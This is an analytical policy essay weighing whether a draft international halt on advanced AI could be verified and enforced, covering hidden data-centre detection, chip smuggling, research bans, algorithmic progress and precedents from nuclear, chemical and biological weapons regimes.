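Permits and company statements come from the owners, who could falsify them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends satellite images, alongside other methods, as an independent check. But paperwork can reveal sites too small to stand out from orbit. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* covers a Bloomberg investigation into planned sites in western China whose developers had named the banned chips in their permit applications. The average site would have had about 3,000 chips and used less than 5 megawatts. These were commercial developers with little fear of their own government, and a secret state project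 would probably disclose less.

Outsiders also learn of secret chip purchases. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes that six news outlets independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. Journalists learned about such deals by talking to the sellers, which suggests that intelligence agencies could learn much more.

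### Checking the diesel estimate

A hidden site could avoid transmission lines by generating its own electricity, but it would need fuel. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate in *If Anyone Builds It* that 10,000 of the most advanced chips would need about one tank truck of diesel a day, and that 200,000 would need 20 trucks.

Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of one truck of diesel a day is somewhat low, so it understates their own case. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 10,000 chips draw 15 megawatts, or 360 megawatt-hours a day. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a good generator turns roughly 40% of that into electricity, so the site would burn 90,000 litres a day. A large tank truck carries about 40,000 litres, so the site would need two or three trucks a day. One truck is about right for the chips alone, since an H100 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, but servers and cooling roughly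 double the total.

The same arithmetic gives very different results for large and small sites:

| Chips | Power | Equivalent in households | Diesel deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.5 MW | 400 | One truck every two weeks |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 12,500 | 2–3 trucks a day |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 125,000 | 22–23 trucks a day |
| 200,000 | 300 MW | 250,000 | 45 trucks a day |

Anyone watching the roads would notice 22 fuel trucks a day. But 320 chips, which could exceed the draft's training limit in 90 days, use only about as much power as a large office building, so no satellite analyst could pick them out. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. A site just under that size could hold about 67,000 chips, roughly 200 times as many as are needed for a forbidden training run.

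Physical signals will also get weaker if chips keep improving. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that leading systems' computing power per watt rose 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, the power needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 150 megawatts to about 35 in five years. A halt that also stopped the production of better chips would largely prevent this.

### Combining weak signals

Advocates of a halt can reply that no single signal has to be reliable. Suppose a hidden site could be detected in five ways, through its heat, power supply, construction, chip purchases or staff, and that each has a 30% chance of alerting somebody. If the signals are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or 17%, which leaves an 83% chance of detection. The formula is the same as for sampling recorded jobs, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, but *n* is now the number of signals and *p* the chance that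 each one works.

Real signals aren't independent, because a competent cheat tends to be careful about everything. Suppose each signal has a 50% chance of exposing a careless cheat but only a 10% chance of exposing a careful one, and half of all cheats are careful. The average is still 30%, but the overall chance of detection falls to 69%. It is 97% for careless cheats and only 41% for careful ones, who are the greater concern. If all five signals always succeed or fail together, five are no better than one.

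False alarms reduce the value of the signals further. Suppose one of 1,000 buildings that might hold AI chips contains a secret project, and each of the five independent signals wrongly flags an innocent building 5% of the time. About 226 innocent buildings would trigger at least one signal, so a flagged building would have less than a 0.4% chance of containing the project. Waiting for at least two signals to agree would reduce the false alarms to about 23, but it would also cut the chance of catching the project from 83% to 47%.

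People also have to judge what an anomaly means, and an honest government can easily look guilty. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a critique of one proposed agreement between the United States and China, says the plan's weakest point is people's conduct rather than its technology. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says that smuggling could leave even China unsure where its chips are. China could then want a deal but be unable to prove that it had no secret project, while American officials would suspect it of hiding the missing chips.

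Detection also has to come in time. A programme with a 10% chance of discovery each year has an even chance of going undetected for more than six years, and a 97% chance of going undetected for 90 days. Late discovery was often good enough for nuclear weapons because making bomb material took years. Iraq still had no bomb after nine years. A developer who already has the chips could finish a forbidden training run within three months. Building a large secret data centre would take longer and give outsiders more chances to notice, so the low chance of discovery in time applies mainly to small sites.

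### Whether small hidden projects fall behind

Some researchers accept that small projects will escape detection but argue that this matters less than it seems. *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Kokotajlo, makes the main version of this argument. It recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies keep developing AI in the meantime, but in data centres that both governments can monitor.

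Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress would be in large data centres owned by big companies. If nearly all of it is monitored, a secret project could use only the rest, and the monitored companies should stay well ahead of it. He thinks such a project would be too small to pose much of a threat for a couple of years, but could pose one over decades.

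The AI Futures Project has also estimated how many chips could go missing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, reports that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. A passage quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of chips without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. It assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. Members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about secret projects and say they remain substantially uncertain.

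These estimates are reasonable guesses, but outsiders can't confirm them. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips in China alone made up about 3% of the world stock at the end of 2025, twice the share that the plan expects to be untraceable. But the Chinese government could probably find many of those chips if it tried.

One per cent would have been 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about an eighth of what OpenAI had. A single site of that size would use as much power as Colossus and would be hard to hide. The low end of the estimate, 0.1%, is a more realistic worry, because it would still be enough for dozens of forbidden training runs.

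Some people fear that even a small project could succeed quickly. Kokotajlo responds that if a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the far larger companies could do it in a few months without an agreement, so having no agreement would be even more dangerous. This is a strong reason to prefer an imperfect agreement to none, but it doesn't show that the agreement would hold for long.

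The claim that hidden projects fall behind supports a slowdown much better than an indefinite ban, because legal projects keep advancing during a slowdown. Plan A lets the world's computing power double about once a year. A hidden project that started with 1% of the total and couldn't get more chips would have about 0.03% after five years. Under a ban, legal projects stop advancing, so a hidden project passes them as soon as it trains a model better than those that existed when the ban began. The hidden project would also be worth more to its owner, since nobody else would have anything to match it.

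This problem gets worse as AI methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, then in just over four years a project with 1% of today's computing power could do what would now take all of it. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 1.3-fold a year, that would take more than 17 years. Astral Codex Ten warns that once someone can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware, no agreement between rivals who distrust each other could work, because anyone might be hiding a few machines. This is one reason Plan A is meant to finish within a decade or two, while the draft halt could last several decades.

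If Anyone Builds It relies partly on fear to close this gap, arguing that governments are much less likely to run secret projects if they understand that success would kill them too. This would probably deter leaders who were fully convinced, but a halt has to survive changes of government and leaders who doubt the danger. Fear of a rival can also encourage secret programmes. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was running a secret biological weapons programme of its own.

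## Restricting research, software and expertise

A hidden project becomes more dangerous as AI methods improve, so the draft halt restricts research as well as chips. The weapons regimes have restricted research much less, mainly because knowing how a nuclear or biological weapon works has rarely been enough to make one.

### Why a design is not a weapon

In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources. Within three years they had a design that apparently would have worked. But they had no uranium or plutonium, and producing these materials is most of the work of building a bomb. More than 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants that produced them, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

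Building from a design also takes hands-on skill that people struggle to write down, which sociologists call tacit knowledge. For example, the United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified material in some of its warheads, in 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, engineers followed the old process in a new plant, but the product didn't work. They spent years and tens of millions of dollars finding out that the original had depended on an impurity nobody knew was important.

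Because germs multiply, materials are a weaker barrier in biology and skill matters more. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo was harmless. The barrier is getting lower, though. In 2017, a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Its members were experienced virologists, but they didn't need a sample of the virus.

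### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch company in the early 1970s. He took them home and helped to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, his network sold centrifuge designs and parts together to Iran, North Korea and Libya through workshops and middlemen in several countries.

Libya, which bought the fullest package, received 20 complete centrifuges, parts for 200 more and drawings of a bomb, and ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better type, all for roughly $100 million. When it gave up the programme in 2003, it had enriched essentially no uranium, and it told the IAEA that it had nobody qualified to assess the bomb drawings. Iran got further, but it first enriched uranium to reactor grade in 2006, 19 years after buying its first centrifuge drawings, having suspended the work for part of that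 time.

The drawings were harder to contain than the parts. Investigators found digital bomb designs on computers belonging to a Swiss family that had supplied the network. The Swiss government destroyed the files, then admitted in 2009 that copies had been found in its prosecutors' archive.

### Paying weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists were poor enough to be tempted by foreign offers. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which in 1994 started paying them to do civilian research. Over roughly 15 years, it spent more than $800 million on about 2,700 projects with over 70,000 participants, or about $11,000 per participant.

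The results are hard to judge because nobody knows how many scientists would otherwise have gone abroad. In a survey of 602 Russian scientists published in 2005, about a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, but those with Western grants were less willing, which is mildly encouraging. But when American auditors checked some of the projects in a similar US programme in 2007, they found that more than half the scientists paid had never claimed weapons experience. At least one former Soviet weapons specialist worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly on making industrial diamonds. Russia left the centre in 2015.

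*If Anyone Builds It* suggests paying AI researchers to do something else in the same way. This would be affordable because there are so few of them. Even paying 5,000 people $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year. But the Soviet scientists needed the money because their employer had collapsed, whereas AI researchers have rich employers who want them to carry on. Payments could make a ban easier on researchers, but they probably couldn't replace it.

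### Secrecy laws and moratoriums

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out independently. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this rule is constitutional. In 1979, the government won an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

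Encryption is the closest precedent for restricting software, and it is a discouraging one. Until 1996, the United States controlled the export of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. The encryption program PGP still spread abroad after 1991, and its supporters printed the source code as a book, which the software export rules didn't cover.

Governments control dangerous pathogen research mainly through funding. In 2011, two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Virologists paused such work for about a year. A US advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the methods, then relented, and both papers appeared in full. The US government withheld funding from some experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017, and Donald Trump ordered another suspension in May 2025. Neither funding pause could stop work funded privately or by other countries.

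Advocates of a halt often cite the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Leading biologists had called a moratorium in July 1974, and seven months later the conference replaced most of it with safety rules, keeping only the most dangerous experiments off limits. The US government relaxed the rules within a few years. If Anyone Builds It describes the result of the conference as a voluntary ban on certain experiments, which is true but leaves out most of this history. Asilomar shows that scientists can stop briefly while they work out how to proceed safely, but a halt would require much more of them.

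### A model is a file

Training a frontier model also takes tacit knowledge. Scher and colleagues cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget to build one. But anyone who obtains the finished weights can use the model without that skill, whereas Libya's bomb drawings were useless without the skill to build from them.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models (those with published weights) at about one terabyte. That fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a gigabit connection. The largest cluster that the draft allows outside monitored sites, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, so it could just about run such a model.

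Deleting a model doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can prove that no copies remain. Developers normally spread many copies across different machines during training and save others, and they are better placed than any outsider to keep one back. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The draft therefore tries to stop dangerous models from being trained at all.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that reactors, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to notice when they cross borders, though Khan's network still ran for more than 15 years. They think governments should set rules for how states behave with AI instead of trying to restrict its development. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argue that safeguards-style checks can't control what people do with open models on their own hardware, and propose taxing developers according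 to the risk their models create. They also claim that frontier training no longer takes a billion-dollar company's resources, but this is overstated, since few of those with the hardware to run DeepSeek's models could have trained them. A halt on training can still work after open models have spread, provided that the ones already published are not dangerous.

### How fast methods improve

Better methods weaken any fixed limit on computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft allows, would then match a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, which would take 100,000 H100s ten weeks. A run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval and which 16 H100s could finish in 18 days, would match one of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, not far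 short of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The true rate could be much higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold for modern models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold for models released from 2023 to 2025. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50.

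The last column of the table shows how long it would be before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. 
A cluster of 100,000 H100s can do the larger run in 90 days.

| Yearly gain | Whose figure | Work done by one FLOP after five years, in today's FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ to match 3 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 32 | 8.2 years |
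| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 243 | 5.2 years |
| 6-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 7,800 | 3.2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 100,000 | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 780 million | 1.4 years |

A sixtyfold gain seems unlikely to continue for five years. MIRI draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation, so a few unusual models can change the result a lot. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar exercise that produced estimates ranging from twofold to 400-fold, and describes the method as quite unreliable.

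There is also evidence for slower progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares old and new designs trained at several sizes. It traces most of the measured gain to the transformer's replacement of an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. According to Epoch AI, the results imply a gain of only about 2.2-fold a year when extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP. The paper concludes that small models have improved far more slowly than people assumed.

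If that is right, it helps the draft, because a cap on training would also limit the gains from better algorithms, and anyone cheating with a small cluster would benefit least from them. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the yearly figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. They also left out improvements in training data, which Ho suspects may account for most of the progress.

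### AI systems that do research

A research ban aimed at people won't work if AI systems can do the research. AI companies already report that their models speed up the companies' own work, but there is less evidence from outside the companies. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Contributors to Codex completed very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% a year later. That suggests substantial help from AI, but it is one project, and writing code is only part of research.

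*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI-run research could keep accelerating without more chips or more human researchers. In the model, this requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough and to get more work out of each chip on the tasks it already does. The first condition looks likely to hold. The second is borderline, because it is met when efficiency grows faster than research staff, and the two have grown at 0.92 and 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 1.07. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability.

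The model leaves out the computation that researchers need for experiments. A halt would restrict that computation, so the danger under a halt is probably lower than the model suggests. Still, existing AI models could do prohibited research at monitored sites even if every human researcher obeyed the law. The draft's assumption that permitted AI models can't advance AI research much looks weaker now than it did in August 2025, so inspectors would probably have to monitor what those models do.

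### The draft's research ban

The draft restricts research into training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the computation it needs. It also restricts work on training across scattered sites, on evading the limits, and on making or designing better AI chips. Officials could extend the restrictions to other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain. They would monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest. Nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

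Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in related fields, punish violations and handle accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present. They would also track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of illegal research.

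Whistleblowers would get anonymous reporting channels, protection for their families and asylum abroad, and non-disclosure agreements couldn't be used to silence them. IAEA safeguards offer informants no comparable protection. Protecting whistleblowers may be the most useful part of the scheme, given how often defectors have exposed secret weapons programmes.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical. Interviewing all 5,000 twice a year would mean about 40 interviews per working day, which two large governments could manage. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and interviewing all of them as often would mean 560 interviews a day. A small group working on an unfashionable approach with ordinary computers might not be on any list of people to interview.

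The case for the ban is that chip limits can't last without it. As algorithms improved, inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Barnett thinks that any halt lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. The ban wouldn't have to be perfect. If it slowed the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency to 1.3-fold, it would take about 22 years, instead of five, before 10²⁴ FLOP could match what 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that a legal ban would deter almost all researchers, because most people don't want to break the law. That is plausible for researchers who publish openly, but much less so for a state programme whose staff would be following orders.

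### Objections to the ban

The ban is broader than Scher and colleagues' word "narrow" suggests. A better training method for medical images may work just as well for a general model, and its inventor may not know this in advance. If Ho is right about data, the ban would also have to cover the industry that prepares training data, in which one company, Surge AI, has more than $1 billion in revenue. Officials could grant exemptions, but researchers would tend to avoid any work close to what is banned.

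A ban on teaching and publishing also directly restricts free inquiry. American courts might reject it, since they never settled whether such a ban was legal for hydrogen bombs. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and say they would rather not do it. They defend it as necessary, which will persuade only people who already believe advanced AI is dangerous.

Governments would also put scientists under surveillance by keeping lists of them, monitoring their jobs and letting foreign officials question them. An authoritarian state could use the same system against dissidents, and the lists would include people with no interest in superintelligence because of what they know. Scher and colleagues answer that a race to build superintelligence is worse for liberty, because a handful of people could end up controlling it. They propose narrow powers and joint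 oversight as safeguards. These might restrain a government that answers to courts, but they seem unlikely to restrain an authoritarian one.

The ban also cannot withdraw models and papers that are already public. People could keep modifying downloaded models on small clusters, and secret projects could still use the published methods. The ban can slow further progress, but each year that governments wait would give cheats better models and methods to start from.

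### Precedents for closing a field

No CBRN regime has suppressed a research field on this scale. The NPT protects peaceful nuclear research. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing weapons but doesn't mention research, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets states make small amounts of nerve agent to test protective equipment. American secrecy law restricted who could learn about bombs while thousands of government scientists went on improving them. Secrecy can attract attention. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

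The controls on smallpox research are the closest precedent for a ban on AI research. A World Health Organization committee reviews what the two permitted laboratories do with the live virus. This arrangement has lasted for decades, but it covers very few scientists and depends on controlling physical samples. The horsepox experiment suggests that controlling samples may not be enough for much longer. An AI research ban would cover at least 5,000 people, most of them at companies that make money from their work, and they could continue that work without any rare sample.

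## Who has to take part, and how refusal is handled

If a halt covered only some countries, AI researchers could move to the others and companies could rent computers there. The weapons regimes had the same problem with reactors, chemicals and scientists. Recruiting members took decades, and some governments, including those of North Korea and Iran, have refused to cooperate.

### How the weapons regimes won members

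In 1963, John F. Kennedy estimated that 15 to 25 countries could become nuclear powers within a decade. Only nine have nuclear weapons today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is only one of the reasons LaRoche and Panda give for this in a September 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarises in Romanian.

The treaty's bargain grew out of Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. Countries that agreed to go without nuclear weapons got access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours weren't building bombs. For many, that assurance probably mattered more than help with reactors. The five nuclear-weapon states promised to work towards disarmament. The world now has over 80% fewer warheads than at the 1986 peak, but none of the five has disarmed, and China and France didn't join until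 1992.

Some countries wanted protection before they would give up the option of building nuclear weapons. The United States promises to defend about 30 non-nuclear allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. South Korea and Taiwan started nuclear weapons programmes but dropped them after the United States offered security guarantees and market access and threatened to withdraw military support. Promises short of an alliance have a worse record. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to send Russia about 1,900 strategic warheads left over from the Soviet Union, in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

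Other governments decided against nuclear weapons for their own reasons. Sweden and Switzerland found them too expensive. Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes after returning to democracy, and South Africa dismantled six finished weapons as apartheid ended. The NPT's 191 parties are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the treaty persuades governments to forgo nuclear weapons.

Governments also made refusal harder by controlling supplies. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agree on lists of sensitive equipment, and since 1992 they have generally sold it only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. The Australia Group has done similar work on chemical and biological equipment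 since 1985. Neither group is based on a treaty or has any way to punish a member, and in 2008 the nuclear suppliers exempted India from the safeguards requirement.

The Chemical Weapons Convention penalizes countries that don't join. Since 2000, it has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some commercial use, with those countries. American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention in 1997, partly because they stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports if the United States stayed out.

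Treaties bind only the governments that sign them, and A.Q. Khan's network had shown how much nuclear technology a few traders could sell. In April 2004, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to ban private groups from working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control the relevant materials and exports. It applies to India, Pakistan and Israel even though they never joined the NPT. A committee collects national reports, but it has no inspectors and imposes no penalties. A similar resolution could quickly oblige every government to restrict AI companies, if none of the five permanent members vetoed it.

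### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In March 1993, after the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal, then suspended the notice with one day left. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused it of enriching uranium in secret. In January 2003, North Korea announced its withdrawal again and argued that it had to wait only the one remaining day.

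North Korea has tested six nuclear devices, in 2006, 2009, 2013, twice in 2016, and in 2017. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the first test, before the other five. By the end of 2017, the sanctions covered most of North Korea's exports and capped its fuel imports. Outside estimates now put its arsenal at about 50 warheads. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

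The MIRI Technical Governance Team, whose members wrote the draft agreement to halt advanced AI, cites North Korea as a good example of how the world can deal with a country that defies a ban. The sanctions may have deterred other countries, but they didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and the AI halt can't allow even one such failure.

### Iran

Sanctions worked better on Iran, at least for a while. They had cut its oil exports by about half by 2015, when Iran agreed to keep enrichment below 3.67% and accept closer inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By 13 June 2025, it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the IAEA estimate in Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). That stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

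Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in nine days later. IAEA inspectors had left by the end of June. In November 2025 they were back at several sites that the strikes had missed, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and American and Israeli forces hit nuclear sites again.

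By late 2026, IAEA inspectors had almost no access in Iran. They visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other site, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. On 13 November, the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Two days later, an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

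The strikes seriously damaged the plants. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild them. But the strikes also ended the inspections that had tracked the uranium. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the attack began. Libnanews reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Libnanews also notes that a failure to verify isn't evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

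The Security Council has been little help. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that when Grossi addressed the Council in October 2026, Russia and China voted against putting the subject on the agenda, but 11 members outvoted them. Either country could have vetoed an actual resolution. A halt that relied on the Council for enforcement would have the same weakness whenever a permanent member sided with the violator.

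### The coalition a halt needs

The United States and China have to join first, because they have most of the chips and the leading developers. If either stayed out, the other would give up its lead or fall further behind. The NPT was easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to sponsor, because they kept their own arsenals while asking other countries to go without nuclear weapons. A halt would require the United States and China to give up the same AI development they were denying to everyone else.

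The chip-making countries come next, mainly Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. They already resemble a small supplier group, since the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed in 2023 to restrict sales of advanced chip-making machines to China. The MIRI team argue that if the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips.

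That would not deal with the chips already sold. Countries other than the United States and China had roughly a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 4 million H100-equivalents. That is enough for 12,500 of the 320-chip clusters that could break the draft's training limit. Countries in Europe, the Gulf and South-East Asia with large data centres would have to join early.

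Almost every other country will eventually need to join, because a country with few chips can still host researchers, a front company or a smuggler's warehouse. The MIRI team wants membership to be at least as wide as the NPT's. They would offer new members supervised access to the coalition's computers, technical help, and a discount on monitoring costs for poorer countries. Countries that stayed out would get no chips and couldn't sell AI services to members. A similar approach worked for the chemical convention, where exporters had a commercial reason to want their own country to join.

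But the coalition has less to offer countries for joining than NPT members had with nuclear power. In the 1970s, a country that wanted a reactor usually had to buy one from an NPT member, whereas today it can download a capable AI model without joining any agreement. The coalition could offer or withhold only computing power, and the value of that offer depends on how tightly the coalition controls chips.

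A looser alternative would keep the NPT's two classes of member. According to Digi24, Google DeepMind researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed letting only countries with adequate domestic regulation own powerful chips. The countries now leading in AI would find that much easier to accept than a halt because they could go on developing it, which is also why the proposal wouldn't stop superintelligence.

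### Why one hold-out matters more

The world has lived with four nuclear-armed countries outside the NPT, but a single failure may be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence. Some made-up numbers illustrate how hard it would be to prevent every failure.

Suppose 20 countries have enough chips to try to build a superintelligence, each has a 1% chance of trying in any given year, and the coalition stops 95% of attempts in time. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds within ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)²⁰⁰, or just under 10%. Over 30 years it is 26%. If the coalition stops only half of the attempts, the ten-year chance rises to 63%.

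Controlling chips lowers the risk mainly by reducing the number of countries that could try. With four capable countries instead of 20, the ten-year chance falls to about 2%. Chip controls also give the coalition more time to notice an attempt and respond.

The MIRI team add that a hold-out's chips would wear out and it couldn't replace them, but better methods could easily outweigh that loss. A country cut off with 10,000 H100s that loses a tenth of them every year would have about 5,900 left after five years. If methods had kept improving threefold a year, those chips could do what would take 1.4 million H100s today, not far short of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If restrictions on research had held the improvement to 1.3-fold a year, they could do the work of only about 22,000. So chip controls can contain a small hold-out for a long time, but only if research also slows outside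 the coalition.

The draft agreement would apply its research ban to members' citizens and companies anywhere in the world. The MIRI team suggest that researchers who move abroad to continue banned work should risk arrest. They also suggest that paying former AI developers to do safer work would make them more expensive for a country that refuses to join to hire. Such rules would be hard to enforce on thousands of AI researchers, many of whom already live outside their country of birth.

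### Whether states would want to defect

All of this would be much easier if governments didn't want to cheat. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a state that understood the danger would have no reason to, because they think anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods dies. They say people who expect defection are picturing a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

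A leader's choice depends heavily on the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. Let *p* be that probability, *G* the value of winning the race, and *L* the loss from extinction. Compared with a world in which everybody stops, racing looks worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. The prize has to be worth more than a nineteenth of the loss if *p* is 5%, and more than 19 times the loss if *p* is 95%, so no sane government would race at 95%.

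But this assumes that everyone else stops. A leader who is sure that a rival will build superintelligence anyway saves nobody by holding back, and may prefer to be the one who takes the gamble. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, where everyone does best by cooperating, but only if they can count on the others. Leaders who are convinced of the danger have no motive to cheat but can still fear that others will, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want monitoring and enforcement.

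They point out that even North Korea has never used its bombs, because its leaders don't want to die. This is fair, but North Korea did build the bombs, despite enormous pressure not to, because it thought they would keep the regime safe. A government that saw superintelligence the same way would build it too, so the argument depends on persuading leaders that superintelligence is different.

In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. She notes that four of the people racing to build advanced AI (Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) also say it could be catastrophic. They are rich, clever and well connected. She asks what exactly would stop them, if they decided together to pause, from winning over the other people they needed, including China's leader.

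People in the field too rarely try to answer this question. Part of the answer is that the four would also have to persuade investors, governments and competitors who don't share their fears. Finke notes that Hassabis and Amodei both said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they would favour a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, though Grace would presumably object that they haven't tried very hard.

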